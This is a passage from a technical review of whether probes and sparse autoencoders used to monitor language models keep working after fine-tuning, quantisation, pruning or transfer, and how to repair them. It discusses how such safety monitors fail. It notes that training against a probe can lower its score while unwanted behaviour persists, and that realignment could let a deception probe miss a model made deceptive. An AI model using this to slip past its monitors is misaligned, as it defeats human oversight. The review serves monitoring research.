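Tsatsos's probes would have made poor filters for new text, even on the models they were trained on. At the default threshold, where the probe estimates a 50% chance that a prompt is unsafe, they flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, but also 29–42% of the harmless ones that sound harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions. A stricter threshold doesn't solve this, because the one that catches 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

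The change of text caused these errors, and changing the model added to them. On the distilled models, the same probes at the same default threshold flagged 38–68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful.

Part of the problem is that the probes respond to how harmful a prompt sounds. On XSTest, their AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that used only the prompt's wording. On OR-Bench, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was within the uncertainty.

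Shire and Kim ran 18 tests of frozen thresholds on a wider range of released updates. AUC never changed by more than 0.006, and no test met Duan's criteria for a probe that needs attention. But with a threshold set for 1% false positives, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in another.

In the ten tests where false positives rose, recall rose too, so the probes flagged more of both the harmless and the harmful prompts. For example, one probe flagged 5% of the safe prompts in XSTest before Mistral-7B was updated to its chat version, and 48% after.

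Missed detections are more dangerous than false alarms, because nobody complains when a probe misses something. When Mistral's chat model was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2, probe recall fell from 74% to 37%, while AUC only fell from 0.978 to 0.973.

Shire and Kim repeated nine of the tests with a more flexible probe, a small neural network. Its false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of them, compared with eight for the linear probe.

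### Probes for information the chat model refuses to give

*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) tested base-model probes on requests for numbers that chat models usually refuse to give, such as the average IQ in a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. The test was whether a probe could predict what the model would say, whether or not it was true.

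Shrivastava and Holtzman trained linear regression probes on the base models of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Yi-6B. Each probe predicted the base model's answer from the activation at the end of a neutral sentence, "This document describes [entity]". They then applied the probes to the chat versions without retraining them, and compared the predictions with the answers the chat models gave after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals.

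On many questions, probes trained on the base model did about as well as probes trained on the chat model. The base-model probes often did much worse for political figures and invented names, although the chat-model probes also did badly in many of these cases. This supports the view that chat training can suppress an answer without removing the representation behind it.

It's weaker evidence that a probe would work as a monitor. The measure is Pearson correlation, which ignores shifts and changes of scale, so it can't detect the threshold errors described above. The reported scores also come from the layer that did best on the test set, so they are somewhat inflated. But a low correlation doesn't always mean the probe failed, because chat training may have changed the answer itself.

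### Why do the studies disagree?

The three studies differ in many ways at once:

| | Duan | Tsatsos | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | Chat | Base | Base or chat |
| Updates | Small adapters, quantisation | Chat models, distillation | Released updates, small adapters |
| Tokens used | Last token | Average of last eight | Average of whole prompt or user message |
| Format | Chat template | Raw text | Raw text or chat template |
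| Layers | Six, all counted | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by accuracy |
| Change in AUC | Median −0.037 for LoRA | −0.011 to +0.027 | At most 0.006 for released updates |

Duan and Tsatsos both report AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so thresholds can't explain why their results disagree. They do explain how a probe can pass Tsatsos's test and still fail as an alarm.

A good part of the gap comes from the difference in tasks. Tsatsos used XSTest, where Duan's probes were also stable, with a median change of −0.005. Most of Duan's large drops came from the probes for personal data and harmful requests.

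But the task can't fully explain the difference. Duan's harmful requests came from the WildGuardMix dataset, which Shire and Kim also used. About half of Duan's probes for this task lost at least 0.05 AUC after fine-tuning, while Shire and Kim's barely changed after released updates. Probes can also get worse on XSTest. According to Shire and Kim, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models to refuse, with just 256 or 512 examples, lowered the AUC of ordinary probes on XSTest by 5 to 10 points, averaged over layers.

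The choice of layer also matters. At layers other than the one they had selected, Shire and Kim saw AUC fall by up to 0.106, or 0.157 with weaker probe regularisation. The figures from Duan and from Bakker and Louizos include layers nobody would pick for a monitor. Still, Duan's probes lost accuracy at most depths after LoRA, and in Tsatsos's study even the worst layer lost only 0.030 with a simpler probe. A few bad layers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

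More training does not necessarily do more damage to a probe. Distillation changed the models far more than a small adapter would be expected to, yet the probes still worked. Short fine-tunes may even do more damage than long ones. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25, 100 and 400 steps on three datasets, and the frozen thresholds were furthest off after 25 steps on all three. The average activation on harmless prompts had also moved about twice as far after 25 steps as after 400. They trained only one adapter for each combination of dataset and step count, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

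The kind of training may matter more. In those experiments, the threshold was off by more than five times as much with adapters trained on safety data as with adapters trained on general instructions. Shire and Kim also summarise a concurrent study of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B, in which most of the gap between frozen and retrained probes appeared after the supervised stage of post-training, before preference training and reinforcement learning. Their own results for OLMo-2 fit this pattern, with the false-positive rate rising almost sixfold at the supervised stage and about 5% at each of the two later stages. But they also switched from raw text to a chat template at the supervised stage, so the format may explain some of that rise.

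Even so, adapters alone don't reproduce Duan's result. Across Shire and Kim's nine fine-tunes, the median change in AUC was −0.009, about a quarter of Duan's median for LoRA. They compared their setup with Duan's and with Bakker and Louizos's but could not explain the difference.

The choice of tokens is a plausible cause, but researchers have only partly tested it. At the end of a chat-formatted prompt, the model is about to begin its answer, so fine-tuning that changes how it answers may change this position more than the rest of the prompt. When Shire and Kim used only the last position in the template, AUC for one update fell by 0.048, whereas it had risen by 0.003 when they averaged over the user's message. But they also chose the layer and regularisation again for the last-position test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token choice.

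The chat template remains untested as an explanation. Tsatsos gave chat models raw text, which they rarely see in use, and he lists this as a limitation. Raw text may make a chat model behave more like its base model, in which case his results would be too optimistic for a deployed monitor. To find out, someone would need to repeat his test on the same successors with the chat template applied, first averaging over tokens and then using only the last token.

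### Probes on a model that is still training

The most severe decay appeared in very small models. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained transformers with eight layers and 256-dimensional activations on 120,000 short stories generated from templates. Probes fitted to these models fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, with all three random seeds. A linear map fitted without labels restored the probes, so the information was still in the activations.

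This doesn't show that probes would stop working this quickly on a deployed model. At the batch size of 128 that Dingeto gives for related runs, 1,500 steps would cover the whole collection of stories about 1.6 times. That is a lot of further training for a model of this kind, and its representations may not have settled yet. The result is more relevant to developers who want to monitor a model during pretraining than to those who fine-tune a finished one.

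Retraining a probe sometimes recovers only part of the loss. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe through training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, using a coding reward. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while probes retrained at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Retraining therefore recovered about half of the loss, whereas it recovered nearly all of it in Duan's tests. The remaining information had either disappeared or become unreadable to a linear probe. The result also shows that reinforcement learning can lower a frozen probe's score, although the models in Tsatsos's preliminary run had barely changed.

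Dingeto found a more extreme example in Pythia-160M, which shows that information a model keeps only because training rewards it can fade quickly when the reward stops. He trained one version of the model with an extra objective that kept 64 chosen words easy to detect in its activations, and new probes for these words had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. After 250 steps of ordinary training without the extra objective, new probes reached only 0.83 to 0.85, and after 2,000 steps about 0.80. New probes on a model that never had the objective stayed between 0.77 and 0.80 throughout.

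All of these results assume that developers do not use the probe's score to train the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that if developers train a model to lower a frozen probe's score, the score can fall while the unwanted behaviour remains.

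## Can a tool move to a compressed copy or to a different model?

An SAE usually still reconstructs activations fairly well after the model is mildly compressed, but many of its latents may become less reliable. Moving a tool to a separately trained model is harder because the two models use unrelated coordinates, and someone must first find a mapping between them.

### Why compression often preserves activations

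Besides quantisation, developers can compress a model by pruning, which sets some of its weights to zero. The simplest kind, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights. A method called WANDA also considers how large the inputs to each weight are. It runs sample text through the model and gives the weight connecting input j to output i the score

score = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over the sample. For each output, it removes the weights with the lowest scores.

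Removing a weight changes output i by W_ij times input j, so WANDA's score measures the size of that change over the whole sample. Suppose a weight of 0.5 has an input of norm 1 and a weight of 0.1 has an input of norm 10. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.1 weight first, which changes the output by 1.0, while WANDA removes the 0.5 weight first, which changes it by 0.5.

WANDA is designed to preserve the output of every weight matrix as well as the model's final predictions. The residual stream is a sum of such outputs, so it should also stay close to the original.

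This doesn't always work. Each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it, so errors can build up with depth. Later layers may also cancel part of an error or be insensitive to it. The predictions are then preserved, but the error still affects a tool that reads the activations in between. The score also only helps preserve outputs on text that resembles the sample.

### SAEs on pruned models

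Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used WANDA to remove half of the attention and MLP weights in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. They then compared the original SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned models. They also tried pruning the original SAEs themselves. These are the shares of variance explained at layer 12 of the pruned Gemma model:

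| Activations | Original SAE | Original SAE, 25% pruned | New SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.883 |
| Attention output | 0.802 | 0.793 | 0.859 |
| MLP output | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.750 |

The original SAE was nearly as good as the new one on the residual stream and clearly worse on the other two. The first MLP figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because the model's loss without any SAE was 5.06 in that test and 3.13 in the rest.

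On the residual stream, splicing in the original SAE also raised the loss by less than splicing in the new one (0.11 against 0.17). An SAE trained on the model it is used on would normally do better, so the new SAE may have been poorly trained, which would make reuse look better than it is. Gupte and colleagues recommend pruning the original SAE as an alternative to retraining that takes less compute, but on the residual stream this did no better than leaving the SAE unchanged.

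We also need the SAE's score on the original model to see how much damage the pruning did. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports this score for Gemma Scope SAEs. The table also gives each model's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Weights removed | FVU | L0 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89 | 410 |
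| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, WANDA | 0.283 | 93 | 489 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, WANDA | 0.373 | 112 | 904 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, magnitude | 0.369 | 53 | 2,359 |
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, WANDA | 0.024 | 11 | 34,020 |

Pruning 30% of Gemma 2's weights with WANDA hardly affected the SAE. Pruning 50% raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by 40% even though more latents were active, which is a sign of mismatch between the SAE and the pruned model's activations. Magnitude pruning did about as much damage at 30% as WANDA did at 50%.

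Borobia and colleagues conclude that SAEs remain usable up to 50% WANDA pruning, partly because the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) stayed low on Gemma 3. But the pruned Gemma 3 has a perplexity of 34,020 and can no longer predict text, so a low FVU doesn't show that the model still works. The FVU may be low because a few outlier tokens supply most of the variance, which would hide errors on ordinary tokens.

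The team also trained new SAEs on the pruned models and looked for matching latents. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents had a close match, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. This difference may partly be an artefact, because the SAEs seem to have started from the same random weights. Training updates rare latents less often, so they could match simply because they had moved less from those starting weights.

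### When perplexity improves but latents get worse

Duan's study of model updates found that quantisation rarely harmed probes, but the results for individual SAE latents are less reassuring. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B to between eight and four bits. At four bits, the weights feeding each output can take only 16 evenly spaced values. If the largest is 0.7, the spacing is 0.1, and a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2.

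Duan ran the original and rounded models on the same text and applied the same frozen SAE to both. For each latent that was active on more than 0.1% of tokens, he calculated the correlation between its strengths in the two models. A latent "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9.

| Bits per weight | Pythia latents surviving | Change in Pythia's perplexity | Gemma latents surviving | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
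|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | +1% | 99% | +3% |
| 7 | 86% | +2% | 81% | −6% |
| 6 | 62% | +15% | 51% | +4% |
| 5 | 38% | +71% | 28% | +18% |
| 4 | 15% | +371% | 12% | +46% |

At seven bits, Gemma's perplexity improved while nearly a fifth of its latents fell below the cutoff. With longer contexts, Duan found that perplexity also improved at six bits, where only half of the latents met the cutoff.

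The Gemma result is weaker than it looks, because the unrounded model already had a perplexity of 459, or 46 with longer contexts. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, measured a loss of 2.52 for the same model on web text, a perplexity of about 12. The texts differ, but a gap this large suggests that Gemma wasn't working normally in Duan's tests. The small improvement in its perplexity is therefore weak evidence that rounding preserved the model's outputs. The Pythia results are more trustworthy but less dramatic: at seven bits, perplexity rose by only 2%, but 14% of the latents fell below the cutoff.

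Most of the latents that failed at six bits had become noisier but still had correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, so the share that survives depends heavily on the cutoff. On Pythia, 80% would survive with a cutoff of 0.8, but only 44% at 0.95.

Weak latents were the most likely to fail. If rounding adds independent noise to a latent's strength, the correlation becomes

correlation = 1/√(1 + r)

where r is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the latent's original strength. With r = 0.25, the correlation is 0.89 and the latent just fails. A latent that varies twice as much has four times the variance, so the same noise gives r = 0.06 and a correlation of 0.97. This fits Duan's results for six bits. When he sorted latents by their highest strength on any token, survival rose from 13% in the lowest quarter to 96% in the highest on Pythia, and from 5% to 92% on Gemma. Researchers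 can calculate these maximum strengths on the original model, before anyone compresses it.

Frequently active latents were also more vulnerable in these tests. This partly supports Borobia and colleagues' finding about rare latents, since Duan used one frozen SAE and didn't have to match two dictionaries.

Survival also varied by layer in the same six-bit Pythia model, from nearly every latent at layer 2 to 62% at layer 4. Perplexity can't capture this difference because it is a single number for the whole model.

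The four-bit figures may be too pessimistic for deployed models, because methods such as GPTQ and AWQ choose the rounded weights more carefully. Duan's measure is also stricter than the one for probes, because a latent has to keep nearly the same pattern of activation strengths across individual tokens, while a probe can keep its AUC if harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones overall.

### Why separately trained models need a translation

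A frozen tool can't run on a model of a different width. Gemma 2 2B has activations with 2,304 entries and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so a probe trained on the first has no weights for the extra entries. Truncating the longer vector wouldn't help, since the 300th entry in one model doesn't correspond to the 300th in the other.

Equal widths are not enough to let a tool move between separately trained models. Separate training runs start from different random weights, and the residual stream has no preferred axes that would make them end up with the same coordinates. A model and its fine-tuned version start from the same weights, so their coordinates stay related.

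Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and activations with 4,096 entries. When Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between them on multiple-choice questions, the average AUC was 0.48, compared with 0.97 for probes on their own model. Individual results ranged from 0.20 to 0.70. A score of 0.20 means the probe's direction happened to point largely the wrong way in the other model.

### Model stitching

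Chen and colleagues translate between models by fitting an affine map, which consists of a matrix and a constant vector. They tested pairs from the same family: Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The method has four steps:

1. Pick a layer in the smaller model, then find the layer in the larger one whose activations are most closely related to it by a linear map.
2. Run both models on the same web text and record the activations, leaving out special tokens.
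3. Fit one map in each direction: x_large ≈ U·x_small + u and x_small ≈ D·x_large + d. The training loss also penalises round trips that don't return to the starting activation.
4. Combine the maps with the tool's weights.

To use the smaller model's SAE on the larger model, one could map each activation down, run the SAE and map the reconstruction back up. Because the maps are affine, these steps combine into a single new SAE:

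W_enc′ = W_enc·D and b_enc′ = W_enc·d + b_enc

W_dec′ = U·W_dec and b_dec′ = U·b_dec + u

For a probe, the new weights are Dᵀw and the new constant is b + w·d. A steering vector v becomes U·v, without the constant u, because it is a change in the activation rather than a position.

The formulas work only for SAEs that take raw activations. Chen and colleagues trained their own SAEs for GPT-2 because OpenAI's SAEs normalise each vector first, which an affine map can't reproduce.

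### How well do stitched tools work?

SAEs transferred poorly without further training. Each cell gives the score on the original model, then the score on the larger one:

| Pair | FVU | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 0.17 → 0.52 | 0.36 → 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 → 0.39 | 0.08 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.21 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.85 |

Moving an SAE from a base model to its chat version usually works far better than this. One reason for the gap is that the transferred Gemma SAE can read and write in at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions, so it misses anything in the rest.

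The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, SAEs initialised this way reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less compute than SAEs trained from scratch. Fitting the maps took about 1% of the compute of a full SAE training run.

This saves compute only if the smaller model's SAE already exists or is needed anyway. Training that SAE takes about two-thirds as much compute as training the larger one from scratch, which is more than the transfer saves. The estimates also leave out the compute needed to run the models and collect activations. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more compute than it saved. Chen and colleagues' fitted curves also suggest that the head start shrinks as training continues.

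Probes transferred better. On eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M, with no labels from Pythia-160M, was about as accurate on the larger model's translated activations as a probe trained on that model directly. Probes that used only a few SAE latents were less consistent, and did badly on programming languages and human languages until they were retrained on the same latents.

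Steering results varied even more. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that make Gemma 2 2B answer in another language, then moved them to the 9B model. These are the shares of answers in the intended language:

| Language | 9B model's own vector | Vector from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
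| French | 9% | 69% |

French is an odd case because the 9B model's own French vector barely worked. Vectors for languages common in web text generally transferred better. A plausible reason is that the maps were fitted to mostly English web text, so errors along directions used for Greek or Czech hardly affected the training loss.

The same problem may explain why steering for answer formats transferred poorly between the chat versions. Chen and colleagues suspect their maps couldn't translate template tokens, which don't occur in ordinary web text.

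They also compared types of latent. They had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, for example turning a sentence about buying fruit into one about fostering animals. Latents active in every version counted as structural, such as one for the last comma in a list, and the rest counted as semantic. They then checked whether each latent's estimated effect on the next token was similar in both GPT-2 models. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, but semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly, so a researcher studying one specific concept can't rely on the average result.

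### Relative representations

Stitching needs a new pair of maps for every pair of models. Relative representations describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of examples, called anchors, so one probe can work on several models without any fitted maps.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and an anchor's activation is (1, 0), so the angle between them is 53°. If another model's activations for the same texts are rotated by 90°, they become (−4, 3) and (0, 1), and the angle is still 53°. A probe with weights (1, 0) would score the first activation 3 in the original model and −4 in the other, but a probe that uses the angle would give the same score in both. Real models aren't exact rotations of each other, so this method has to be tested on them.

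Bakker and Louizos used 300 or 600 prompts from the training data as anchors. For each text, they joined the activations from all layers into one long vector and computed its angle to every anchor's vector:

r_i = arccos( g(x)·g(a_i) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a_i)‖) )

Here g(x) is the long vector for text x and a_i is anchor i. With 300 anchors, every model produces 300 numbers in the same order, whatever its width or depth. Moving a probe to a new model requires running the anchors through that model but doesn't require labels. Joining the layers also removes the need to match layers between models. However, the resulting probe has no single direction to use for steering.

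The table shows the average AUC for three kinds of task: finding the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, detecting unsafe responses, and predicting early whether a maths solution will be correct. For each target model, the team chose the transferred probe by testing candidates on the other models.

| Dataset | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, new model |
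|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat (safety) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Anchored probes worked about as well as ordinary ones on the model they were trained on, and they kept most of their accuracy on other models. When transferred between Llama and Mistral, anchored probes averaged 0.94, while ordinary probes did no better than chance.

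Recall fell more than AUC, dropping from 82% to 64% on BeaverTails and from 66% to 53% on Toxic-chat at a 10% false positive rate. Any error from reusing an old threshold would be additional.

The multiple-choice results may overstate how much transfers, so the safety and maths results are better evidence for monitoring. The multiple-choice activations came from just before the model answered, and anchored probes could identify the option it was about to choose almost perfectly, even in a new model. On MMLU and SciQ the models were usually right, so a probe that detects only the chosen option would also score well at finding the correct one. This would explain why probes transferred best to the models that answered most accurately (rank correlation 0.98), and why every probe moved to Llama-3.2-3B was near chance on TruthfulQA, where that model got only 56% of answers right.

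Those results were less consistent on models outside the original group. On Toxic-chat, transferred probes scored 0.88 on OLMo-3-7B but 0.67 on GPT-OSS-20B. On maths, they scored only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on that model reached 0.79, so its activations did contain the information that the transferred probes failed to detect. GPT-OSS was the only mixture-of-experts model in the maths tests, but it is unclear whether that explains the low score.

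Changing the data as well as the model made transfer harder. Probes trained on BeaverTails scored 0.65 when applied to a new model on Toxic-chat, compared with 0.80 for probes moved from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails and a new model.

Anchors can also help when a model is updated. In Bakker and Louizos's refusal fine-tuning experiment with Qwen2.5, anchored probes that used all layers held up better than ordinary probes, both after fine-tuning and after quantisation. If developers rerun the anchors through the updated model, any rotation affects the anchors and the monitored prompts in the same way, so it cancels out.

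A shift doesn't cancel out in this way. Two perpendicular activations of length 1 are 90° apart, but if the same vector of length 1, perpendicular to both, is added to each, they end up 60° apart. So anchored probes can fail after an update that moves all activations in one direction.

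## How can a mismatched tool be repaired?

If the cause is a wrong hook point or library setting, the repair is to read the right activations. If the model or the text has changed, researchers have several options, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Repair | What it needs | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scale and offset | Average activations from both settings | Uniform shifts and rescaling |
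| Reset a probe's threshold | Harmless prompts like those the probe will monitor | A wrong false-positive rate |
| Realign activations | The same unlabelled texts run through both models | Rotations and other linear changes |
| Train the tool further | Millions of tokens for an SAE, labels for a probe | New content, changed MLPs |
| Retrain from scratch | Hundreds of millions of tokens or more for an SAE, labels for a probe | Anything the activations still contain |

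### Correcting scale and offset

To undo a shift or a change of scale, run the same texts through both models and calculate the mean activation m and the typical distance from the mean s for each. Then correct every new activation x before the tool reads it:

x_corrected = m_old + (s_old / s_new)(x − m_new)

This correction doesn't require the old model if someone saved m_old and s_old. The old and new statistics need to come from the same texts, because otherwise the correction also removes differences between the texts.

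The correction helps only if a shift or a change of scale caused the problem. Rescaling didn't improve reconstruction when Lieberum and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2's chat model. For a linear probe, the correction only changes the offset and spread of the scores, so resetting the threshold achieves the same result.

### Resetting a threshold

Shire and Kim run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the probe's threshold so that the intended share of them score above it. With 1,000 prompts and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is about the tenth-highest score. The true rate will then usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%, because only about ten prompts determine the threshold.

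Their second method uses unlabelled traffic. If 2% of traffic scored above the old threshold, they set the new one so that 2% still does. This assumes the mix of traffic stays the same. If attacks have become more common, the new threshold will be too high and the probe will miss more of them.

The choice of harmless prompts matters a lot. In a concurrent study that Shire and Kim summarise, resetting the threshold restored the intended rate only if the prompts came from the population used to validate the original threshold. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found the same when they moved probes between six models from four families. They set a threshold for 5% false positives on harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset, but the transferred probes flagged 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Probes trained on the target model flagged 27%, so the main cause was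 the change of text.

Setting the threshold on half of XSTest's safe prompts gave a false-positive rate of about 5% on the other half. At this threshold, the transferred probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for probes trained on the target model. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that curated instruction datasets, a convenient source of harmless prompts, can differ substantially from what chatbot users write.

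### How realignment works

A new threshold can't restore separation that a probe has lost because the relevant direction moved. Realignment can, by mapping the new model's activations back to the old model's coordinates:

1. Collect texts similar to those the probe will monitor. They need no labels.
2. Run each text through the old and the new model, and record the activations at the same hook point and token. This gives a pair for each text, y_i from the old model and x_i from the new one.
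3. Find the matrix A and constant vector a that minimise the total squared error, Σ‖A·x_i + a − y_i‖².
4. For each new prompt, compute h(A·x + a), where h is the frozen probe.

Step 3 is ordinary least squares. Let X and Y be matrices with one row per text, after subtracting the means x̄ and ȳ. The solution is

A = YᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹ and a = ȳ − A·x̄

If there are fewer texts than activation dimensions, XᵀX has no inverse and many maps fit the pairs perfectly. Ridge regression solves this by penalizing large entries of A.

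For a linear probe, realignment is equivalent to training a new probe to predict the old one's scores, because the old score is w·y + b and the least-squares prediction of w·y is w applied to the least-squares prediction of y. The repaired probe therefore tends to repeat the old probe's mistakes.

Least squares also narrows the spread of the scores. If the map explains 80% of the variance in the old scores on harmless prompts, the new scores have only √0.8, or 89%, of the old standard deviation. With normally distributed scores, a threshold set for 1% false positives on the old scores would flag about 0.5% of harmless prompts, and it would probably miss more harmful ones. The threshold therefore needs resetting even after a successful realignment.

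### Duan's test of realignment

Duan tested realignment in 216 cases, using three of the updates from his study of frozen probes. He fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, on prompts he didn't use for testing. He counted a case as repaired if realignment recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought AUC back above 0.70.

In 105 cases, the frozen probe hadn't become inaccurate enough to need repair. Realignment repaired all of the other 111:

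| Task | Cases repaired, out of 54 | AUC on the original model | AUC after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 51 | 0.855 | 0.853–0.861 |
| Harmful requests | 27 | 0.951 | 0.954–0.958 |
| High-stakes situations | 24 | Not given | Not given |
| Refusal (XSTest) | 9 | Not given | Not given |

Duan's definition of a repair is lenient, since a probe whose AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.69 would count as repaired at 0.71. But the AUCs he reports are much higher than this minimum, and the probes for personal data recovered almost all of the AUC they had lost. These are the best scores that any label-free map reached, so a single method chosen in advance might do slightly worse.

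He also ran two controls. One replaced the fitted map with a random rotation. The other shuffled the pairs before fitting, so each new activation was paired with a different prompt's old activation. Both left the probes much less accurate than no repair, so the recovery depended on pairing activations from the same prompt. A uniform shift or rescaling couldn't have produced the recovery, since neither affects AUC.

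Duan reports that no case needed score calibration, but he judged repairs by AUC, which doesn't change when calibration keeps scores in the same order. His test therefore couldn't have shown whether the scores needed calibration for the old thresholds to keep working after realignment.

### Is a rotation enough?

Dingeto found that an affine map fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs restored probes in all nine cases. Three cases involved models he trained further, and the other six were transfers between models trained from different random seeds.

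He then tested simpler maps on three of these cases. A rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it required changes that stretch or mix directions, with a rank of about 16 to 64 (the number of independent directions affected, out of 256). Changes of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost nothing. Only one of the three cases involved a model that had been trained further, so the result is weak evidence about how much of a typical update is a rotation.

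Alpman and Altun found the opposite when they moved probes between different models. They used the Procrustes method to find the rotation that brings two sets of paired activations as close together as possible. With 600 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset, the rotation gave a typical AUC of 0.88 across four tasks. More flexible maps, including ridge regression and neural networks, matched the old activations more closely but had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.85. The rotation was still best with 20,000 sentences.

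The flexible maps fitted the sentences at the expense of directions the probes used. About 97% of the variance in the sentences' activations was in a quarter of the directions, so fitting those directions well reduced a map's error the most. Ridge regression shrank the quarter with the least variance about seven times as much as the quarter with the most. But 40% of the maths probe's squared weight was outside the high-variance quarter, so the map weakened much of what the probe used. A low error on the fitting texts is therefore not evidence that the probe will work.

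The two studies differ enough that both results could be right. Dingeto had about 27 pairs per dimension, and his stories all came from templates, so the fitting texts closely resembled the test texts. Alpman and Altun had fewer pairs than dimensions in their main test, and the sentences they used for fitting had little to do with the tasks. When they used unlabelled prompts from each task instead, the rotation's AUC rose to 0.90, and a ridge regression that predicted the old probe's scores directly did just as well. An unrestricted map is probably a good choice when plenty of relevant text is available; otherwise, a rotation is safer.

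Transfer also depended on the type of probe. The 0.88 is for probes whose direction runs from the average activation of one class to that of the other. Logistic regression probes tuned for accuracy on the source model transferred less well, with an AUC of 0.91 on XSTest compared with 0.97. They relied more on low-variance directions, which matched poorly between models.

Other projects fit every model to a shared set of coordinates from the start. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) added OLMo to such a system and applied existing probes without retraining them or resetting their thresholds. The probes' average AUC was 0.959, compared with 0.966 on the original models. *SharedSAE* (2026) similarly fits a new SAE encoder and decoder for each model around a frozen dictionary. Six latents checked in the added models kept their meaning, and their strengths correlated with those in the original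 models at 0.64 to 0.99.

### What realignment can't do

Realignment needs the old model, or at least its activations on a set of texts. Saving these activations before retiring a model takes little space. At 16 bits per number, 7,000 activations with 4,096 entries each take up about 57 megabytes, though this covers only one hook point.

A map also can't recover information that the new model no longer represents. Dingeto trained some models to make their activations match reconstructions of those activations. This removed information that probes could previously detect, and new probes trained on the resulting models also failed.

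A more serious problem is that realignment estimates what the old model's activations would have been. This is fine if the probe detects a property of the prompt, such as whether it asks for something harmful, because the right answer is the same for both models. But if the probe detects something about the model itself, the right answer may have changed.

Alpman and Altun tested this with probes that predict whether a model will change its answer to agree with the user. Logistic regression probes had an AUC of 0.82 on the original models and 0.62 after transfer, while the AUC of probes based on class averages fell from 0.78 to 0.71. The original and new models often changed their answers in different cases, so even a probe that exactly reproduced the old probe's scores would have been wrong for the new model.

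Suppose fine-tuning makes an honest model deceptive. On the prompts used for realignment, the original model's activations represent honesty, so the map is fitted to turn deceptive activations into honest ones. A deception probe applied after this map could miss the deception.

The same thing can happen when researchers use an SAE to find what fine-tuning changed. Least squares with a constant makes the average mapped activation equal the old average on the fitting texts, so every latent's average pre-activation returns to its old value. OpenAI's persona study ranked latents by how much their average strength had risen, so realigning the activations first could have removed much of the signal the researchers were looking for.

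Leaving the activations unadjusted can also make the effects of fine-tuning hard to interpret. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports that raw activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity above 0.96, while the similarity of their SAE latents fell as low as 0.557. Some of that difference may be new behaviour, and some may be latents crossing their thresholds because of small shifts. Realignment would reduce both, so it can't distinguish between them. To study the change, researchers can use tools trained on both models, such as crosscoders, or SAEs trained on the difference between the two models' activations, which Hu and colleagues list among earlier approaches.

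### Training an SAE further

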